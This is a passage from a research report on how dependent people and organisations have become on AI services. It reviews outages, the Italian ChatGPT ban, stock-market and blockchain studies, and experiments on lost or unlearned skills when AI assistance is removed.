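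In all five cases, the models worked. The faults were in the systems used to reach and manage them, and they started with routine changes or automated jobs, not with attackers. Automation also made the two July outages worse by undoing part of the recovery. This is a small sample from one company, and OpenAI may write detailed accounts only of incidents it understands well. But it suggests that better models won't by themselves make AI services much more dependable.

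Anthropic had a comparable failure on 26 and 27 March 2026. Two Claude models returned errors for nearly ten hours because of a network problem in Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to a copy of its notice, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). Claude had also failed on and off for about seven and a half hours on 3 March. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records that the errors came back after the first attempts to fix them.

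Some outages start in infrastructure that AI services share with many other online services. A fault at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 American reports on Downdetector, and one at Microsoft's nine days later led to nearly 96,000. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare kept people from reaching ChatGPT and many ordinary websites. These are the clearest examples of common-cause failure, and an office that subscribed to two AI services could have lost both. The more often such failures happen, the less protection a second provider gives.

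### How much harm did the outages do?

The table applies the four grades of harm to the main outages. The grades are minimum estimates because they reflect only what companies, universities and reporters documented at the time.

| Outage | What failed | What carried on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Up to 35% of ChatGPT requests; AI features in other companies' software | Most requests, even at the peak | Some tasks stopped |
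| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Access to ChatGPT and many websites | The AI models | Some tasks stopped |
| Claude, 26–27 March 2026 | Some requests to two models | Claude's other models | Slower work |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and file features for some users | Service for other users | Slower work |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, 3 September 2026 | Three services for many users, and at least one product built on them | Gemini, according to Google's records | Some tasks stopped |

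During OpenAI's outage in June 2025, ChatGPT users whose requests failed could often get through by trying again. The outage was harder on companies that had built OpenAI's models into their own products. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) records that Prepr, a software firm, listed its AI features as disrupted for almost 20 hours. That is longer than OpenAI's own outage, but Prepr's staff may have fixed the problem earlier and not closed the notice until the next morning.

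The September outages also spread to other products. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, an AI coding tool, went down because Grok and Claude had. Duke University's IT office treated the loss of ChatGPT and Claude as a fault in a campus service and posted updates on its status page until they returned (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). In an undated notice about an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, University of Iowa ITS said it had seen no direct effect on people on campus and suggested that they try again in a few moments.

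None of these accounts mentions a failure of payments, hospital treatment or electricity. That is reassuring, but the outages were short and mostly partial, and people can put off a lot of work for three hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* describes a longer outage of ordinary office software, which lasted 24 hours.

There is also little information about smaller losses. Providers can count failed requests but not the deadlines their customers miss, and those customers have little reason to publicize either. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can quickly lead to lost revenue and delayed decisions, but he gave no figures for 3 September. Nobody recorded whether people who carried on without AI that morning did worse work. Economists have studied how suddenly losing AI affects output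 by comparing people's work before and after outages and bans.

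## Natural experiments: what changed when access was cut

A ban or an outage takes AI away from keen and reluctant users alike, so researchers can see how the same people manage without it. Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure dependence, because the two groups differ in other ways. Keen users, for example, may be more skilled or have more work to do.

### How a ban or an outage becomes an experiment

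Suppose a government bans the credit office's AI system, and the office's output falls from 100 reports a week to 90. A public holiday might explain part of the fall. If a similar office across the border kept its AI and went from 100 reports to 96 over the same weeks, the best estimate is that the ban reduced output by 6 reports a week, which is the fall of 10 minus the 4 that the office would probably have lost anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that output at the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers test this assumption by checking whether output at both offices changed by the same amount in earlier weeks, and by repeating the calculation for a date when nothing happened.

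An outage usually affects every country, so researchers have no unaffected offices abroad to use as a comparison. They compare the hours of the outage with the same hours on other days.

Both methods tend to find small effects. Researchers can rarely see who was using AI, so they average over users and non-users. If a fifth of analysts use it and losing it cuts their output by 30%, total output falls by only 6%. Some users will also find another tool or a way round the ban, which makes the measured effect smaller still. A small average effect can therefore hide serious trouble for a few people.

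### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people in Italy officially had no access until 28 April. Several groups of economists studied what happened to programmers, because many programmers work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published while the ban was still in force, compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy at the same time. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers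 had spent those two days finding a way round the ban. But only about 2% of programmers released software on a typical day, and broader measures of the same people's work showed no clear change.

A year later, the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 programmers and found that losing access to ChatGPT had no clear effect on total output. Experienced programmers worked much as before, although they resolved somewhat fewer reported bugs and requests. Novices, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

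The researchers suspect that ChatGPT had been giving novices wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. If they are right, the novices relied on ChatGPT too much but did not depend on it, because their work improved when they lost access. The researchers also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted the novices.

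Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban on the same website and found nearly the opposite.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after |
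| Main measure of output | Whether someone did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes made and changes proposed each week |
| Effect of losing ChatGPT | No clear change overall; novices did more | 6.4% less output; novices lost the most |

The studies probably disagree mainly because they differ in length. A programmer who loses ChatGPT can still finish the code she was working on, but the loss hurts her work later, when she has to start something unfamiliar. Bonabi and colleagues make roughly this argument, pointing out that software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback. They also found that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, an effect that would be hard to detect in a four-day study.

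The choice of measure could matter too. Someone who goes from ten code changes a day to six still counts as active. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted each person's actions.

In a longer study, other differences between countries have more time to affect the results, and more people learn to use a VPN, which should make the ban's measured effect smaller. Bonabi and colleagues also report that reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6% once ChatGPT returned. This result is hard to interpret because their model compares it with the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so renewed access alone doesn't explain the rise.

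Four weeks of data are better evidence about dependence than four days, so the 6.4% loss deserves more weight than the novices' brief improvement. But both studies measured the loss of one tool while others remained available. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, which completes code as people type, worked throughout the ban.

Financial analysts' work is much closer to that of the credit office. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The design is good because news about a company reaches both groups. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports resembled AI-written text, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT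 was the cause. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign that the market was working less well.

The analysts' work became both slower and worse by the grades of harm used earlier. This was only four months after ChatGPT's release, which is too soon for much deskilling. More likely, the analysts had taken on a workload or adopted a routine that depended on having ChatGPT.

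### Stock markets during outages

Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can use these records to study outages of an hour or two. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during the outages, according to *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Lee's profile of Cheng. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, and for those whose shares were held largely by institutions that trade often. We would expect this pattern if professionals were using ChatGPT to digest announcements.

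*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies how ChatGPT outages affected trading by small private investors, known as retail investors. It compares trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average, with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. OpenAI's reports gave some indication of the cause of 11 outages, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes was related to the stock market.

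So some people put off trading when they couldn't consult ChatGPT. The two studies disagree about whether it had been helping them.

#### Do investors learn from AI or make the same mistakes?

Both studies found that during ChatGPT outages, prices moved less in response to trades and fluctuated less overall. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. Trades by someone who understands a company's accounts better than the rest of the market push the price towards its proper value, and there was less of this trading without ChatGPT. The other study argues that ChatGPT had been leading many investors to make the same mistake at once, and calls it a "belief homogenizer".

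Some arithmetic shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of 100 investors misjudges a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average judgment is off by about $1 ($10 divided by the square root of 100). If all of them get the same wrong answer from the same AI system, the average is off by the full $10. In between, when the correlation between any two investors' errors is *r*, the typical error in the average of *n* investors is:

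$10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If investors' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 100 investors is off by about $3.30. Adding more investors hardly helps. The average of ten thousand would still be off by $3.16, compared with 10 cents if their errors were independent.

He's results fit this account. During outages, investors disagreed more about individual stocks, judging by indirect measures based on trading volume. Stocks also moved together less. Within industries, the strongest common movement explained 14.1% of the variation in returns, compared with 20.8% at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, while company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%. Owning many different shares protects investors only against the company-specific kind.

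These findings alone can't settle the dispute, because good information also makes people agree. Later price movements are a better test. If investors sell because they have learned something true, the price should fall and stay down, but if they have overreacted, it should recover. He found that heavy retail selling normally preceded a small price fall over the next few minutes and a recovery within three to five days. This pattern was weaker during outages, as expected if ChatGPT encourages people to overreact.

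That is reasonable but not strong evidence for He's view. There was no such reversal after heavy buying, and several of the differences between outages and normal times were only marginally significant. The study has more than 1.5 million observations, but the 27.5% figure rests on far fewer, because the market as a whole has only one return at any moment, however many stocks are in the sample. For market-wide volatility, the sample is effectively 21 outages and the days around them, so a few turbulent comparison days could change the result a lot.

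In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found some longer-run evidence for their view. They used the drop in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on AI. Share prices came to reflect a company's prospects better when its investors relied on AI more. But companies that attract investors who use AI may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to value.

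Both sides could be right, because they studied partly different people. Cheng and colleagues' result was strongest where institutions were active, while the study by He tracked retail investors. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records of what users had asked an AI service and found signs of both effects. AI use was associated with better-informed trading, but also with shares that were harder to trade without moving the price.

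The balance may also change as more people use AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which the first users bring new information into prices, while later users mostly add to the shared errors. In the stock data, the gains in efficiency peaked around mid-October 2023, about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight of Cheng and colleagues' outages came before then, which would help explain their more favourable result. But at least nine of He's 21 outages did too, so timing doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ.

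Other evidence supports the narrower claim that ChatGPT gives investors similar views. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades began to match the judgments of AI tools almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that the match weakened during outages. Research by Even-Tov and colleagues may point the other way. It reportedly found that the shares investors held became more correlated with one another during the Italian ban. That suggests ChatGPT had been helping people to spread their risks, though people with varied portfolios can still have the same opinions as everyone else.

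Cheng worries about nearly everyone using the same AI tool. There would then "only be one voice in the market", he told Lee, and prices could go badly wrong if that tool had poor information. He is less worried about outages, because large institutions already use several AI systems. Having several would keep them trading if one failed, but different models can make the same mistakes.

In this case, the AI is more dangerous when it is working than when it is unavailable. During an outage, investors postponed a small share of their trades and the market became calmer. If the AI gave many investors the same wrong answer, the error would affect far more people, with no visible sign that anything had failed.

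### Running a system and changing it

The most detailed recent evidence comes from cryptocurrency trading. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions at 17 companies that make AI models. Each lasted between one and 24 hours and affected software developers. Wu compared these disruptions with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public record of transactions. Some Ethereum traders use automated programs to exploit brief price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges. The blockchain shows when these traders release new programs and when their existing ones trade.

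| Activity on Ethereum | Rate compared with normal |
|---|---|
| New trading programs, during hours when OpenAI had an outage | 0.68 |
| Traders releasing a new program, on the day of an eight-hour disruption | 0.67 |
| The same, one day later | 0.82 |
| The same, two days later | 0.66 |
| The same, three days later | 1.23 |
| Price-difference trades by existing programs, during any company's outage | 0.99 |

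Releases of new programs fell by about a third, while the programs already in use kept trading. The traders apparently used AI to write and test the programs but not to run them, since the programs have to act within milliseconds and a request to an AI model takes seconds.

Wu can't see which traders use AI, so something else might have caused the fall. But the same traders released about as many programs of other kinds as usual, and the result held when Wu accounted for cloud outages on the same days. Traders released only about four of these programs a day across all of Ethereum, though, so a fall of a third means one or two fewer. The estimates for the first and third days after a disruption could easily be due to chance. Over all four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so traders seem to have delayed some of the work and caught up on only part of it by the end.

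Wu repeated the analysis on another blockchain, Base, and found similar but weaker results. Running programs carried on during outages, with one exception. Some programs force the sale of a borrower's collateral when a loan becomes too risky, and these sales fell to between a fifth and a half of their normal rate. They depend on sudden price movements, so the timing may be a coincidence, but Wu leaves the question open.

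A similar split could occur in other organisations. Suppose the credit office used AI to build a program that calculates companies' debt ratios. The program would keep working during an AI outage, so a manager might conclude that the office didn't depend on AI. But suppose the accounting rules then changed, or someone found a mistake in the program, and nobody in the office could correct it without AI. If the office instead asked an AI model to write each report, an outage would stop its work immediately, as it did for the coding tool Cursor in September 2026.

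Dependence on AI for changing a system is easier to overlook, because the system can run normally for months. It tends to matter in emergencies such as a financial crisis or a cyberattack, when people have to change their systems quickly and a normally harmless delay of two or three days could do serious damage.

### When another model is available

In June 2026, programmers lost access to one of the best AI models but could switch to another immediately. A US export control directive led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and had never used Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was the strongest Claude model still available, and had scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test.

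The Fable 5 users switched within a day. Before the suspension, 82% of the code changes they proposed with Claude named Fable 5. During the suspension, less than 1% named Fable 5 and 75% named Opus 4.8. They proposed about five changes a day throughout. Having Fable 5 raised the share of changes that made it into a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. After Fable 5 returned, most of their work stayed with the replacement, and only 27% of their changes named Fable 5.

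That is only weak evidence against lock-in to a particular model, because Fable 5 had been out for just three days when the suspension began, hardly long enough for programmers to come to depend on it. The measure could also have missed a decline in code quality, since more than 90% of changes made it into projects and, in a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved 95% of their own changes.

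The programmers in Hua's study gave up one model but still had AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have managed without any. Wu describes closer evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). Customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, perhaps because they had learned good answers from it. In that job, heavy use seems to have left people more capable on their own. But support questions often recur, so workers can reuse good answers, which is less true of analysing an unfamiliar company's accounts.

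### Why a lost morning says little about a lost year

The studies of the Italian ban, and most of the stock-market research, are now mainly of historical interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky, citing OpenAI, report that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. It now has about twelve times as many. It also makes far fewer mistakes, so novices today might well lose something by giving it up. A repeat of Cheng and colleagues' study could find a much larger fall in trading, because more investors now use AI, or a smaller one, because they have more alternatives to ChatGPT.

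Even an up-to-date study of outages would miss much of what happens in a long interruption. Suppose the credit office writes ten reports a day with AI and four without it. A one-day outage leaves it six reports behind. If the analysts can write one extra report a day, they catch up in six working days and the year's output is unchanged. After six months without AI, or about 125 working days, the office is 750 reports behind. Overtime won't clear a backlog that large, and the bank will probably have found another supplier.

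But six months also gives people time to find another AI system or get better at working by hand. People behave differently depending on how long they expect to wait. Many of Wu's traders seem to have put off their releases during outages of a few hours, although other companies' models were often available. Hua's programmers, who had no date for Fable 5's return, changed models at once. Multiplying the loss from a short outage can therefore overestimate the loss from a long one, because people haven't yet adapted, or underestimate it, because they are only postponing work.

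During a short outage, people also still have everything AI has already produced for them, including finished drafts, working programs and summaries of documents they haven't read. These go out of date over months. The longest interruptions in these studies lasted four weeks, in Italy, and 19 days, for Fable 5, and in both cases people could use other AI tools. No study has observed people who had used AI heavily for years and then lost all access to it for months.

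## Controlled experiments: how people perform when AI is taken away

In these experiments, researchers randomly give some people an AI assistant, then take it away and give everyone the same test. The groups should be alike apart from the AI, so a difference in their scores is good evidence that the AI caused it. Researchers also know who had the assistant, whereas economists studying bans and outages usually have to guess. Most of these experiments found that people who had just used AI did somewhat worse without it than people who had never had it. The sessions are short, though, and a low score can have more than one cause.

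### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose the credit office loses its AI system and an analyst hands in a poor report. She may have lost the skill of writing good reports, or she may never have learned it because the office already used the AI when she joined. Or she may be able to write a good report but think it isn't worth the effort when the system will be back tomorrow.

| Effect | What an experiment would show | What would help |
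|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | The same people do worse than they did before using AI, even when they try hard | Practice |
| Skill never learned | Beginners who use AI improve less than beginners who work alone | Teaching, and time to learn |
| Effort withheld | People skip questions or rush, and do better when something depends on the result | A reason to try |

The first two are both deskilling, and the office could need months to reverse them. Withheld effort might disappear once a manager explained that the report was urgent. Experimenters often measure only the final score, which combines the effects of all three.

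### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?" The assistant was then removed, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

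The second experiment repeated this with improvements. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with five questions before the assistant was removed and three after.

| Final problems, without AI | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
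| Experiment 1, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in each experiment, but the large gap in the first is hard to trust. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure the rest could do basic fractions. This removed weak participants working alone, but those with AI could stay in by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule cut the control group from 163 people to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185. These exclusions could explain the whole gap. If the 43 people missing from the control group would have solved a tenth of the final problems, the full control group would have averaged 57%, the same as the AI group.

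Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The 6-point gap was statistically significant and is the better estimate for fractions. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was 7 points, although the participant counts given for this check don't quite add up.

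AI may well make people give up sooner, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, the largest and most careful of the three, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%. A difference at least that large would turn up about one time in four even if AI had no effect. The skip rates differed significantly in the other two experiments, but the first had the exclusion problem and the third was small.

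The skip rates also help to separate withheld effort from missing skill. Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, those skips would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. Some of those may have been careless, since nobody had money at stake. But the control group had also just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, and practice helps. In the second experiment, it did as well on the final problems as on the easier ones at the start. Lost skill is the least likely explanation, because adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour.

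#### Asking for answers or asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, and those who wanted answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with. The comparison therefore can't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. As the last row shows, people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. Neither group had used AI, so those who ignored it were probably keener or better at fractions. All the groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start,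 but such a short, easy test is a poor measure of patience.

Liu and colleagues themselves warn that this comparison may not be causal. A fair test would assign the type of help at random.

### School mathematics, with and without guardrails

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Every exam question closely resembled a practice question.

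The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some students practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

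| Condition during practice | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, leaving them 17% below those of students who had only books. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores, with a plausible effect ranging from about 3 points worse than books alone to 2 points better. GPT Tutor's guardrails seem to have removed most of the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't mean that students had learned more.

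Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from students. GPT Base was right only about half the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing its error rate on each practice problem with students' results on the matching exam question. Its logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. The students' most common request was for the answer. Both findings suggest that students copied answers without working through them, so they missed the practice that the others got. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, which would probably make copying even more tempting.

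Both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades, so the students had a reason to try in the exam. The result is therefore better evidence of a failure to learn than the fraction experiments, where people could give up without penalty. The students had put in less effort during practice, when effort would have taught them something.

Students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. A trainee in the credit office might likewise feel well prepared until they first had to work without AI.

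### Programmers learning something new

Experienced workers are still beginners with an unfamiliar tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

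The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available marks. They were not significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

This is the clearest case of a skill that people never learned rather than lost, because they had never used the library before. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. The AI users therefore got less practice in the skill they would most need to check AI-written code. Shen did the research on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, and the finding does not favour the company's commercial interests.

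Shen and Tamkin also watched the AI users' screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. The four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The difference is large, but the groups are tiny and people again chose their own approach.

In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a firmer warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment site and used the recordings to check for cheating. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, but some may have done so anyway. This could have made the measured gap larger or smaller, depending on which group cheated more.

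### Losing a skill or gaining less of it

To tell these apart, researchers need to test people before they use AI as well as afterwards. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this with 124 adults, using logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Participants first worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, and then alone again. The help came from a simple program that revealed the correct place of one object at a time, for a small deduction from the participant's reward.

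All three groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group offered expensive help and 1.32 in the group offered cheap help. At the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had any. People offered cheap help therefore seem to have gained less, but the evidence for this is weak because chance could fairly easily produce a difference of this size in overall improvement.

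Some experiments have found that using AI improves people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system commented on their attempts, and they improved a lot.

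An older experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared mathematics hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors and with no help. People gained 17% with ChatGPT's hints and less than 2% without help. Those given ChatGPT's hints received prepared explanations and could not ask a chatbot to do the problem for them.

In these cases AI explained things or gave feedback, and people still did much of the work, which fits the result for GPT Tutor. But as Fan points out, researchers have randomised only the kind of assistant people get, never how much of the thinking they do. The kind of assistant doesn't settle this, because a student can ignore a hint and a programmer can study a finished answer closely. The harm therefore probably comes from handing over the thinking, but this has not been proven.

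### When promised help fails

In all these experiments, people in the AI groups could use the assistant before losing it. In an outage at the credit office, an analyst may also have planned her whole day around a system that is down when she arrives. Losing help she expected could leave her worse off than if nobody had ever offered it.

A 2026 laboratory experiment tested how 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest performed when they unexpectedly lost access to AI. The researchers told some students they would have no AI, gave others ChatGPT throughout, and promised it to the rest but then staged an IT fault that made it unavailable. The students then did timed reasoning and writing tasks based on the GRE, a test for admission to postgraduate courses.

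The students whose promised help failed wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected any. Neither group had used AI in the session, so the difference can't come from one group losing skills or failing to learn them during it. The students may have withheld effort out of annoyance, or had trouble changing plans. Either way, the result suggests that people may do worse in an outage than they normally do without AI. If the credit office normally writes four reports a day without AI, it might manage only three on the first day after its system fails.

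Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone a chance to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that in fact gave wrong ones. The students who had suffered the fault were more likely to accept its answers. Surprisingly, the fault seems to have made them less suspicious of AI, though they may instead have had less confidence in their own answers and so been readier to replace them. The results are preliminary, and the 71 participants were split into three groups of only about 24, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

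### What people do instead

Test scores don't show how people rearrange their work when AI is gone. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to avoid them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

Some participants asked other people for help, though they worried about being a nuisance. Two found this more useful than the help they usually got from AI. They also went back to ordinary web searches, which now felt slow and laborious. The teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime to make up for the slower pace.

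Others did the work less well or not at all. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't need to be perfect, and put off some other tasks until the study was over. An undergraduate gave up organising information, and said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

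Of the grades of harm, these ten people experienced slower work, worse work and tasks that stopped, all within four days. But several understood their work better and felt that it was more their own, and some realised that they had been delegating tasks central to their profession.

Oh and colleagues chose people who were already dependent on AI and told them in advance that they would have to do without it, so their experiment is weak evidence about typical users or sudden outages. They also had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of the work. The people with most to lose could decline to take part, as the undergraduate's remark shows. But the diaries show that people choose what to give up, which the experiments miss. Credit analysts would presumably postpone the least urgent reports first, so if their output fell by a third, its value to the bank might fall by much less.

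But not all of the diarists' coping methods would work in a real outage. They could ask colleagues who still had AI. If a whole office lost it together, everyone would need help at the same time, and there might be few people well able to give it.

### What minutes-long sessions cannot show

These experiments can't show whether established skills fade, because twenty minutes of AI use can interrupt practice but can't wear away an ability that someone built up over years. We can't learn from them, for example, whether analysts who never write a report unaided lose 2% of their skill a year or 20%. Measuring that kind of loss requires observing people who already know their job, such as doctors, for months.

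Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so some of the gap may be trouble adjusting that disappears within an hour. A few researchers have waited longer before testing. According to Fan, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. This makes a lasting effect on learning more believable, at least when people use AI to study.

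The damage from using AI must level off over repeated sessions, or people must recover between them. If every session took another 6 points off a person's score, someone who could solve 77% of fraction problems would be unable to solve any after 13 sessions, which plainly doesn't happen. The damage could still add up slowly, particularly for students who copy answers every week. Small experiments can't detect such gradual changes, so *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) followed mathematics students for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

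A programmer who did badly on the Trio quiz could probably learn the library in a day or two if her job required it. If she had that time, needing to catch up would be a minor drawback of having used AI for the original task. But she might not have it in an emergency, and after several years of working this way she could have dozens of such gaps to fill at once.

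## Field observation and surveys: skills after months of AI use

The best evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills comes from doctors who used AI for months and then worked without it. Doctors in Poland seemed to get worse, but studies in Norway and Japan found no clear decline. The evidence is stronger that students who use AI fail to learn skills in the first place. Opinion surveys and observations of programmers' behaviour mostly show what people believe and prefer, which is a poor guide to how well they could work without AI.

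### Doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI is an image-recognition system, not a language model, and the doctor still does the rest of the examination.

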